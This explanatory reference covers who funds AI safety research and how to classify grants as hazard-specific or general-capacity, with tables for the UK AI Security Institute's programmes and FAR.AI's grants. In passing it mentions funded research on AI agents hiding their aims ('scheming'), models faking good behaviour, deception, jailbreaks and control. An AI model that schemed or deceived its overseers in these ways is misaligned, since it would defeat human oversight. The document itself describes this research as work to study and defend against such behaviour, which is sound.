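# Government, industry and philanthropic grants for AI safety: who funds specific hazards and who funds general capacity

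## What hazard-specific and general-capacity funding mean, and how to classify a grant

Grants for AI safety pay for work that lowers the chance of AI causing serious harm. A university laboratory might receive one to test whether a chatbot gives useful help to someone making a weapon, and a charity might receive one to run a course for people who want to enter the field. Governments, AI companies and foundations all give such grants, and the sums have grown fast. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of this work, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

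People who follow AI safety funding often say that governments and companies pay for work on particular dangers, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, and that philanthropists pay for trained people and lasting organisations. This is plausible, since a minister or an executive may have to answer for a particular disaster, while nobody answers for a shortage of researchers. Checking it means sorting the published grants one by one, and the result depends a good deal on how the categories are defined.

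The funders fall into four kinds. Among government bodies the main name is the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government that studies the most capable AI models and also gives grants. Companies act together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and that manages a grant programme called the AI Safety Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, sits most naturally with the companies, because its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. The main science foundation is Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund and which pays mostly for academic research. Philanthropic funds make up the fourth kind. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, draws chiefly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)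 draws chiefly on that of Jaan Tallinn, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) sets out in its profiles of the field. (Manifund is itself a small funder, an online platform where applicants post their proposals in public.)

These kinds overlap in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* is a pooled fund, meaning one grant programme that several funders pay for, and its donors include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn as well as the four companies.

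### Hazards, risk factors and three kinds of funding

A hazard is a way in which AI could cause harm, specific enough to trace from cause to injury. Examples include a novice using a chatbot to grow a dangerous virus, criminals using an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, and misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A risk factor is a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe without being a way of causing it, such as haste among rival developers or a shortage of people who can test models. Driver fatigue is a risk factor on the road because it makes black ice, fog and other hazards more dangerous. Work on a risk factor therefore tends to help against several hazards at once.

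Hazard-specific funding pays for work on one named way AI could cause harm. For example, the AI Safety Fund gave the California Institute of Technology a grant for AI-driven detection of biological threats. It is one of eleven grants in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

General capacity means the people, organisations, tools, data and institutions that help with many hazards at once. The same council might train paramedics, who will attend the skidding car, house fires and heart attacks. Coefficient Giving funded general capacity in 2025 when it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for newcomers to AI safety. This grant is also field-building, the part of general capacity that recruits, trains and connects people working on AI safety.

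Societal resilience funding makes sectors that use AI, such as health or finance, better able to withstand its failures and misuse, much as a backup generator helps a hospital whatever cut the power. The AI Security Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants have this purpose. The institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for applicants, shows how this category borders on the other two by contrasting "model-focused" and "systems-focused" approaches to AI-generated misinformation. The programme would not fund training a model to make fewer factual errors, which is model-focused, but it would fund helping people trust legitimate digital content even when much AI output is unreliable, which is systems-focused.

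Both approaches, though, concern misinformation. They differ in where they apply the remedy, so a systems-focused project can be entirely hazard-specific. The institute's own list includes both hazard-specific and general projects. Under health, it suggests AI tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would defend against people who want to build pathogens but against little else. Under its cross-cutting headings, it suggests incident reporting, better pricing of AI risk by insurers, and identifiers for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on digital platforms with limited supervision), all of which would help with many hazards. Classifying the whole programme as "societal resilience" would hide these differences.

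### Target and form

Each grant has a target and a form. The target is what the work protects against (one hazard or many) or whom it protects (a sector of society). The form is what the money pays for and on what terms. A grant may fund a project, which is a specified piece of work with a fixed end; general support, which an organisation spends as it judges best; training, which here includes courses, fellowships and events; or infrastructure, such as offices, databases and reporting systems.

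Whether a grant is for a project or for general support does not reliably show whether it targets one hazard or builds general capacity. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, runs a programme that pays outside technical teams. Its *Foundational Research Grants* lists nine sets of grantees, most of which received project money for broad questions. Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford studied what access to a model an auditor needs, which matters for audits of both biological misuse and misalignment. Peter Henderson at Princeton studied the safety of different ways of releasing models. The Python Software Foundation's grant combined infrastructure with a narrow target. The foundation received money to improve the reporting of security incidents in the Python Package Index, a public library of code that programmers download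 and build upon.

General support for groups with one main concern is also common, though harder to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, for "General support of Technical Research". Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, and most of its practitioners pursue it because they worry about misalignment. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years to expand the work of Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how models might fake good behaviour and how to keep control of them if they do. Coefficient Giving's account of the grant does not include the terms, but the stated purpose is closer to supporting a whole team than to funding a defined study.

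### Rules for classifying a grant

The following procedure handles most published grants. The order matters, because the later rules deal with what the earlier ones leave unsettled.

1. Read the purpose of the grant and set the funder's label aside.
2. Ask whether the output would still be useful if the named hazard vanished. Almost anything has some leftover use, so the question needs a threshold: would a funder who cared only about the other hazards still pay most of the bill? If so, the target is many hazards. If the output is useful mainly to one industry or public service that relies on AI, the target is a sector.
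3. Record the target and the form separately.
4. Allow "mixed" where the purpose covers several classes and the funder gives no split.
5. Count the grants, and count the money.
6. List the doubtful cases, move them to the other class, and run the count again.

The first rule is needed because a funder can change the label on its grants while their purpose stays the same. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation that started in 2022, twice received general support from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists $625,000 under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists $2.16 million under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" (Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation). The descriptions of FAR.AI's work are nearly word for word the same. A count by label would put the first award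 under hazards and the second under capacity, although FAR.AI could spend either as it liked. Schmidt Sciences made a similar, smaller change when it renamed its programme from "AI Safety Science" to "Science of Trustworthy AI". Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave* now lists the FAR.AI project under the new name, with the same description that previously appeared under the old one.

Classifying the recipient is no substitute for reading the grant's purpose either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns a cause area to each of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended that year, based on a brief look at their websites. This is quick and separates AI from biosecurity well enough, but an organisation with a broad mission can win a narrow grant, as FAR.AI has several times.

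The fifth rule matters because the number of grants and the amount of money can give opposite pictures. Manifund found that BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants, had made 1,276 of them by November 2026, worth $9.15 million in total. Coefficient Giving's public list for its main AI fund has 189 grants for the whole of 2025, worth $324.3 million. BlueDot looks like the largest funder in the field by number of grants, but all its grants together were worth less than a third of one award that FAR.AI received in September 2025.

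### A biology benchmark, and alignment research

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can use to score a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes the AI Safety Fund's funding of one on laboratory virology, the Virology Capabilities Test. Under the second rule, the target of such a grant is one hazard, because a funder worried about cyberattacks would have no reason to pay for virology questions if AI posed no danger in biology. The benchmark resembles infrastructure because it outlasts the grant and several companies can run it on each new model they build. However, a tool counts as general capacity only when it serves many hazards, however many people use it.

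A grant is harder to classify as hazard-specific when it pays for a method as well as questions about one hazard. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and a sound protocol for virology can be partly reused for cybersecurity. If the grant's stated purpose is the protocol, it targets many hazards. If the purpose covers both the protocol and the questions without saying how much money goes to each, "mixed" is the best classification. Some grant titles are too vague to classify. FutureHouse, an AI Safety Fund grantee, received money for "Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation" in AI-driven experimental design, and that description alone doesn't show whether the concern is pathogens, chemistry or something wider.

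Basic alignment research is harder to classify. It tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, so it can count as work on a single hazard, misalignment. It can also count as general capacity, because other safety work depends on it. Developers stop a model from helping with a bioweapon or malware largely by training it to refuse, and if that training does not hold, the refusals fail for both.

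The second rule gives different answers depending on how broadly misalignment is defined. If the end of misalignment means only that systems never pursue aims of their own, people would still try to trick models into dangerous answers, and research on making training hold under attack would keep its value. If it means that every model always does exactly what its developers intended, even when a user is trying to break it, much misuse would vanish too, and alignment research would no longer be needed. The narrow definition is better for sorting grants, because the broad one counts much of the misuse problem as misalignment and leaves the categories of little use.

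Under the narrow meaning, grants can be sorted by output. Apollo Research received money from the AI Safety Fund for monitors that detect "scheming", in which an AI agent hides its real aims, and that grant targets one hazard. Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland holds a grant for protecting a model's alignment against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards) and hostile retraining. Despite the word "alignment", that grant targets many hazards, since an attacker may want anything. Some grants pay for "alignment research" with no further detail, and those belong on the sixth rule's list of doubtful cases. That list can be long. The Alignment Project, a £27 million pooled fund that the AI Security Institute set up, has 60 first grantees, and treating alignment as a foundation rather than a hazard would change the category of most of them.

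### FAR.AI and its several funders

In January 2026 FAR.AI announced that it had secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). It named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund as its principal supporters. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance division, support at least 20 fellows a year, and run more events, including three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two.

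FAR.AI did not say how much each funder gave, but two of the awards are public. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, recommended $6.65 million in April 2025 for events, outreach and the staff who run them, according to Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*. In September it recommended $28,675,000 over three years for a larger research team, an internship and fellowship programme and a governance team, according to *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* on Longterm Wiki, a site that gathers grant records. The two awards total $35.3 million, which already exceeds FAR.AI's figure of "over $30 million" without counting the other four funders. FAR.AI may have counted on a different basis or rounded down. Either way, the five funders gave very unequal amounts. The AI Safety Fund shared a little over $5 million among eleven grantees in the round that included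 FAR.AI, an average of about half a million dollars each. CSET does not name FAR.AI among its grantees, though it presents its list as a selection.

The purposes also differ. FAR.AI's award from the AI Safety Fund is for "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", which, judging by its title, addresses a broad question. Schmidt Sciences paid for a project on AI-driven deception and disinformation, which is one named hazard or possibly two. In 2025 it also made Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, an early-career fellow. The fellowship supports one person's work on a fairly specific problem, finding and removing hidden behaviours in advanced systems.

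Adding up these amounts can lead to double counting. Schmidt Sciences funds FAR.AI both directly and through the AI Safety Fund, so a table that lists grants from both funders will count some dollars twice. Tallinn's money can also reach FAR.AI by two routes, through SFF and through the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI makes grants too. In *Grantmaking*, it describes a programme that gives money from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant to academics nominated by experts, including Panda. Manifund warns that its own table double counts some money, but judges that this does not much change the overall picture.

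The remedy is to count each dollar once, at the same stage for every grant. The choice of stage affects the classification as well as the total. The $12 million from Open Philanthropy funded a grant programme, which is general capacity, but the money that reached Panda was a project grant. Counting at the last recipient gives more information about what work was done, but it is possible only where the intermediary publishes its list of grants. Multi-year awards need a similar decision, since $28.7 million over three years can be counted in full in 2025 or as about $9.6 million a year.

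The next table applies the rules to eleven of the grants FAR.AI has received from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving. It leaves out the $12 million for regranting. Most of the amounts come from Longterm Wiki. The rest come from the funder's pages, including Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, which also mentions the award for a coworking hub.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Target | Form |
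|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Language model misalignment | $464,000 | One hazard | Project |
| Dec 2022 | General support | $625,000 | Many hazards | General support |
| Dec 2022 | Interpretability (study of a model's inner workings) | $50,000 | Many hazards | Project |
| Dec 2022 | Prize for finding tasks that larger models do worse | $50,000 | Many hazards | Project |
| Jan 2024 | Alignment research projects | $646,000 | Doubtful | Project |
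| Apr 2024 | General support | $2.16 million | Many hazards | General support |
| Apr 2024 | Events and outreach | $1.8 million | Many hazards | Training |
| 2024 | Coworking hub in Berkeley | $1.7 million | Many hazards | Infrastructure |
| Jul 2024 | Alignment research projects | $680,000 | Doubtful | Project |
| Apr 2025 | Events and outreach | $6.65 million | Many hazards | Training |
| Sep 2025 | Larger research team, fellowships, governance team | $28.68 million | Many hazards, disputable | Mixed |

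The eleven grants total $43.5 million. Five of them fund projects, but those five make up only about 4% of the money. On the strictest reading, only one grant concerns a single hazard, and it accounts for 1% of the total. Including the two doubtful alignment grants brings this to three grants and 4% of the money.

The September 2025 award to FAR.AI is harder to classify. FAR.AI's research covers robustness against attackers, deception by models, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), so "many hazards" seems right, but a reader who regards it as mainly a misalignment laboratory could reasonably disagree. Reclassifying the award as hazard-specific would raise the hazard-specific share of grants only modestly, to four of eleven, but would raise the share of money from 4% to 70%. Because that difference depends on one judgement call, the share of money should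 be reported as a range, with the judgement explained.

The grant amounts are less certain than they look in a table. Longterm Wiki's list gives $680,000 for the July 2024 alignment grant, while Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* gives $2.4 million for what appears to be the same award. With the larger figure, the three alignment-related grants would make up nearly 8% of the total instead of 4%.

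General-support grants are hard to classify even when they are clearly worded, because the funder pays for a share of everything the organisation does. FAR.AI, for example, runs workshops and a coworking space but also does hazard-specific work. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, it announced that it would assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI models for the European Commission, together with SaferAI and SecureBio. Someone classifying a general-support grant could in principle split it in proportion to the organisation's spending, but few grantees publish accounts in that detail. The split would also be partly arbitrary, because a grant that covers the rent frees other income for the biology work. It is better to record the grant as "many hazards, general support" and note any single hazard that dominates the organisation's work.

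### Limits of a count

Even when grants are carefully classified, a count treats all work in a class as equal. A virology benchmark that every developer runs before releasing a model and one that nobody uses after publication each count as one project on one hazard. Similarly, a training grant's value depends far more on how many participants later do useful research than on how many attended.

Funders' public lists can also omit large grants. Manifund noticed that Coefficient Giving's public database was missing three awards it had announced in 2026. They are $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Together they come to about $240 million, roughly the same as the total for the 75 grants the database showed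 for 2026 in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund. Anyone classifying grants from the database alone would therefore have missed about half the money. At least two of the three awards fund work on alignment and control, where classification is most open to dispute. The OpenAI Foundation's grants are even harder to assess, because it said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million for what it calls AI resilience but had published no list of those grants by 1 November.

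Published entries also change. Manifund recorded that the 2025 total for another Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, and it suspects that the funder redated or reclassified some grants. Anyone who repeats a count should keep a dated copy of the list.

A list of grants also doesn't show which work would have happened without them. Some of FAR.AI's workshops, for example, might have gone ahead on another donor's money, in which case a grant for them funded less new work than its size suggests. A grant's additionality is the work that would not have happened without it. Estimating it requires evidence about what other funders would have done, which funders seldom write down.

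## Government programmes: the UK AI Security Institute and other public funders

The AI Security Institute has run three grant programmes and publishes enough about them to check whether governments fund work on particular dangers. The Systemic AI Safety Grants support research on how society can cope with AI, the Challenge Fund supports research on AI security, and the Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and foundations for alignment research. The British government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its name changed in February 2025, so documents about the earliest grants use the old one.

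### From £8.5 million to 20 seed grants

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The government said it would turn the most promising proposals into longer-term projects and might provide more money later, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Under the AI Safety Institute's guidance for applicants from the same month, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the institute would first make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for "more substantial proposals".

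Until then the AI Security Institute had mostly tested models, for instance by measuring how much one could help with a cyberattack. Its *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains that systemic work would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less vulnerable, possibly using AI.

Applications for the UK government's £8.5 million in AI safety grants opened on 15 October 2024. The first phase was worth £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the maximum of £200,000, and the rest was to follow in later phases, according to the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Applicants could study how AI might expose weaknesses in society over the next two to five years, gather data that nobody yet had, or test a remedy.

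The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which supports research in businesses, ran the competition. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation, the main distributor of public research money in Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the institute received more than 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofit organisations. More than 150 external reviewers narrowed these to 82, which a panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed on merit and potential impact. The institute then chose 20 winners, about one in four of the shortlist and one in fifteen of all applications.

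The institute designed this phase to lead to another. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), which answers applicants' questions, lists finding promising directions for larger grants as one of the main tests of success. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which dates from around the middle of 2025, describes the 20 projects as under way and the application window as closed, and mentions no second phase. No report of one had surfaced by November 2026. The institute has therefore accounted publicly for at most £4 million of the £8.5 million. It has not publicly explained what happened to the rest, which it may have spent on systemic safety in some other way.

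The missing phase makes the first less valuable. A year is long enough to find out whether a question deserves more work, but a group that finds it does must then look for another funder.

### What the 20 awards pay for

The table below classifies the 20 awards by the rules in the first section. The classification is this reference's own, based on the project titles (some shortened here) and the institute's brief summary of the portfolio, which describes themes but doesn't match each one to a project. All 20 awards have the same form, because each pays for a described research project.

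| Award | Organisations | Target |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alan Turing Institute | One hazard: disinformation |
| Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity | Oxford, McGill, Mila | One hazard: false information |
| PRIV-LOC, on working out locations from images | Southampton, University College London, Queensland University of Technology | One hazard: loss of privacy |
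| WearAI, on AI in smart wearable devices | Glasgow, Edinburgh | One hazard: loss of privacy |
| C3Infer, on running AI models confidentially | Imperial College London | One hazard: exposure of data (doubtful) |
| AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Edinburgh | One hazard: harmful interaction between agents (doubtful) |
| Cooperative behaviour of systems of generative agents | King's College London | One hazard: harmful interaction between agents (doubtful) |
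| CLIO, on language models in clinical use | Newtons Tree | Sector: health |
| AEGIS, on investment strategies | Edinburgh | Sector: finance |
| Agentic AI in judicial decision-making | Ulster | Sector: law |
| Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Leeds | Sector: telecoms |
| SAFEHAZ, on high-hazard environments | Health and Safety Executive, Emlyn Square | Sector: hazardous industry |
| Synthetic data in autonomous vehicle development | Coventry | Sector: road transport |
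| Guiding the boots on the ground | Cambridge, Anglia Ruskin | Sector: public services |
| Workforce development for safe cyber-physical systems | King's College London, Seabot Maritime, Frontier Robotics | Sector: robots and autonomous vessels (doubtful) |
| Safety of operating systems AI agents | Oxford | Many hazards |
| Learning infrastructure for AI safety incidents | Nottingham | Many hazards |
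| Work for AI Safety | Queen Mary University of London | Many hazards |
| AI and Hard Choices | Oxford | Many hazards (doubtful) |
| BRA(AI)N, on resilience and accountability | East Anglia, Sussex | Unclear |

Of the 20 awards, eight concern a sector, seven a single hazard and four many hazards, and one has a title too vague to classify. The classification is doubtful or unclear for six of the 20, so the totals should be given as ranges.

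The two awards on groups of agents are hard to classify. A funder who worried only about disinformation would have little reason to pay for a study of how agents cooperate in games, so by that test the awards target one hazard. But interaction between agents can cause very different harms. Pricing agents might learn to collude against customers, for example, while agents that manage a network might knock one another offline. Someone who sees interaction as a setting for many harms would move both awards to "many hazards". C3Infer could also move there, because secure ways to run a model could protect the model itself as well as users' data. So could the workforce project, because skills in supervising machines carry over between industries. *AI and Hard Choices* could move the other way, because someone could read its subject, how an AI system should choose when none of its options is clearly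 best, as work on misalignment alone.

Depending on how borderline awards are classified, four to nine target one hazard, three to nine target many, and seven to nine target a sector. In every case, each class has fewer than half of the awards. The fifth rule also requires a count of the money, but the institute published only the maximum grant of £200,000 per project. If every project received the maximum, the shares of money would match the shares of awards.

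The hazards in the titles are false information, loss of privacy, exposure of data and trouble between agents. None of the titles names biological weapons or cyberattack, the two dangers people most often mention when they say governments fund hazards. None of the awards pays for courses or fellowships for future AI safety researchers, but some grant money goes to research that would lead to training for people who work alongside AI. One title includes the words "Workforce Development", and the institute's summary mentions AI risk training for union workers.

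The institute describes the programme as "societal resilience", which fits better than either "hazard" or "capacity", though not perfectly. Thirteen of the 20 awards fit this description. The eight sector awards fit it directly, and five others also aim to help people or institutions cope with AI: two on false information and one each on wearables, workplaces and learning from incidents. Four more, the operating systems project, the two on cooperation between agents and *AI and Hard Choices*, are about how AI systems themselves behave, and any of them could have belonged to a programme on AI alignment. C3Infer, PRIV-LOC and BRA(AI)N fall somewhere between these two groups. The resilience label also overlaps with the hazard label, since a project that helps the public during a wave of disinformation fits both.

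The programme also aimed to establish a field of research, which a count of grants by title misses. The institute hoped to reach groups that it knew little about or had underestimated. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that grantees would have to present work in progress at regular meetings, and that it would count a shared understanding across the group as a sign of success. The 20 awards name 48 project leads, many from disciplines such as law, engineering and business that previously had little to do with AI safety. The government was therefore funding field-building through grants that look like ordinary research projects. Whether a field formed depends on what those 48 people did after the year ended, and the absence of a second phase makes it harder for one to form.

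### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on misaligned AI systems. Its call covers alignment research, which tries to build systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and control research, which tries to stop such actions even when a system attempts them. The institute opened the programme on 30 July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Grant recipients could also receive computing resources and advice from the institute's researchers, and start-ups could seek investment from the private funders in the group.

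The Alignment Project was worth about $20 million at its launch. Transformer, a news site, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had paid for about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its main funder, and its estimate covers a much narrower class of work than the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for that year. By that estimate, a government programme briefly had more to spend on basic alignment research, which may underpin other safety work, than the largest philanthropist had spent the year before. Philanthropy has since moved far ahead. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution alone is more than four times the size of the enlarged Alignment Project.

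The fund grew to £27 million in February 2026. At launch its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several private funders joined later. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12 million increase. No other backer's contribution is public, so it is impossible to say how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

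OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted and would not influence the selection, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Renaissance Philanthropy, another new backer, administers the money. The institute's rules allow each funder in the group to score applications by its own criteria, so OpenAI's statement describes the company's own choice rather than a requirement.

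The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to the institute's page, 101 of them were shortlisted and 60 won grants. The overall success rate, about one in thirteen, was close to that of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, but six in ten of the shortlisted alignment proposals won, against one in four in the earlier programme. Shortlisted applicants worked for several weeks with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped them improve the research plan and the budget. A separate panel then assessed the proposals, so that sponsors did not judge work they had helped to write.

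The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Five of them show how much ground "alignment" covers:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes explanations and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive to act as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive. LawZero also tracks where web data came from, to help the model separate fact from opinion.
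- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. They ask how a system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what happens when developers design it to remember some things and forget others.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With present optimisers nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.
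- Ben Van Roy at Stanford is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk.
- John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a study of what data an agent needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes this project and Van Roy's.

Under the narrow meaning of misalignment, Van Roy's project clearly targets one hazard. LawZero's mostly does too, although better tracking of sources would also help against false information. Silverstein and Ganguli's project looks closer to "many hazards", because a more predictable optimiser would help anyone who wants a model to have, or lack, a given property. Bergemann and Morris hope to inform both developers and governments, so "mixed" suits their project best. The programme's call asks for ways to reduce risks from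 misaligned systems, so classifying by stated purpose would put all 60 awards under one hazard. Classifying by outputs would probably spread them over three classes.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute said that £27 million was available and that 60 projects had won grants. Its *The Alignment Project* page later listed over £27 million awarded to over 60 projects. If the later figures are right, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the maximum in the other two programmes.

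In February 2026 both the institute and the government said a second round would open that summer. By August the project's site listed the project as closed to applications and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute has not given a reason, and no later announcement had appeared by November.

### The Challenge Fund

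The institute launched its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025. The £5 million programme offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The full £5 million would fund at least 25 grants. Universities and nonprofit organisations anywhere in the world can apply for projects on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and failures of AI in finance, healthcare or energy.

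The call lists more security hazards than the Systemic AI Safety Grants do, and it is probably the closest of the three programmes to the popular picture of government funding. The fund as a whole still has a mixed target, because the institute also accepts proposals on other topics in AI safety and security. The grants page describes the call but does not list the winners, so the awards cannot be counted from it.

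Unusually, applicants must offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", which makes additionality a formal requirement. Applicants have a reason to claim that no one else would pay, and the institute can check this only in part, for instance by asking about other applications. Reviewers can still use the requirement to reject a project that a university would have carried out anyway.

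### Public money outside the institute's grants

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest public programme for technical AI safety research in Britain, about twice the size of the enlarged Alignment Project. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams that work on category theory, formal verification and the use of AI in society. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together, and formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a written specification. Such a proof could help against any danger that someone can specify precisely, so these project grants support work that could apply to many hazards. ARIA has also joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on the safety of interacting agents.

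The American government funds similar work through AI Forge. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, runs the programme with the National Science Foundation, and a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology works with them. According to Manifund, AI Forge supports university-led research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. All four subjects apply across hazards, although control is arguably mainly a defence against misalignment. Awards are about $1.5 million over one year, several times what a project receives annually from the British institute's Challenge Fund. The second cycle is open to American universities, with abstracts due on 6 November 2026.

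The National Science Foundation had previously funded AI safety projects through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a 2023 grant programme paid for partly by Open Philanthropy. If public programmes were listed by name, Open Philanthropy's contribution would be counted as government money, the same double-counting problem that arose with FAR.AI.

Canada supports the Alignment Project through its AI Safety Institute and the research organisation CIFAR. The amounts of their contributions have not been published. The European Commission has supported hazard-specific work more directly in at least one case. FAR.AI, SaferAI and SecureBio are assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for the Commission, which will be able to use the assessment in its own decisions.

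Britain also spends much more on named hazards outside its grant programmes than through them. On 24 October 2026 the government set out about £600 million for AI, largely for defence against threats to health and security, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. The next table classifies the package's main security items and the other public programmes with known amounts.

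| Programme | Amount | Target | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | Many hazards | Projects |
| AI Forge (United States) | About $1.5 million for each award | Many hazards | Projects |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million at first | One hazard: cyberattack | Infrastructure |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | One hazard: biological threats | Infrastructure |
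| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | One hazard: biological threats | Mixed |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | One hazard: cyberattack | Infrastructure |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | One hazard: cyberattack | Infrastructure |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | £120 million | Many hazards | The institute's own budget |

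The split of the cyber money comes from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Security Matters reports the £8.22 million for the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together universities, the intelligence agencies and companies. The government hoped that its funding would attract private investment.

Biological and cyber defence receive £295 million of the October package, about half of it, so the common view describes this spending quite well. Officials chose the two hazards that a minister would find hardest to explain after a disaster. But they put most of the money into national laboratories and centres, which could outlast any single project, and very little of what they announced will reach outside researchers through open competition. The AI Biosecurity Lab will be a lasting organisation that works on one hazard, a combination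 that the contrast between "hazards" and "capacity" leaves out.

Some of the £295 million counts as hazard funding only under a broad definition, because it pays for defence against threats that exist without AI. The Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, only some of which will come from people misusing AI. The government has published few details about how the lab will work. If most of its effort goes to natural outbreaks, it will be a public health project that uses AI, and only part of its cost will count as AI safety spending.

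The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute funds general capacity, because the institute tests models for many kinds of danger. It already employs more than 100 technical staff. The sum is about three times the combined announced value of the institute's three grant programmes, and companies and foundations supplied part of that value. A study of grants alone would omit the government's largest contribution to general capacity in AI safety, the institute itself.

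Companies are also contributing in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide researchers with up to £200 million of credits for free use of their models in the biosecurity work. Nvidia separately pledged computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on AI agents.

### Why public grants favour fixed projects and established institutions

Universities lead 17 of the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants. The others went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator; and Newtons Tree. The AI Security Institute had invited a broad range of applicants, including civil society groups and entrepreneurs. Its rules help explain why most of the winners were universities.

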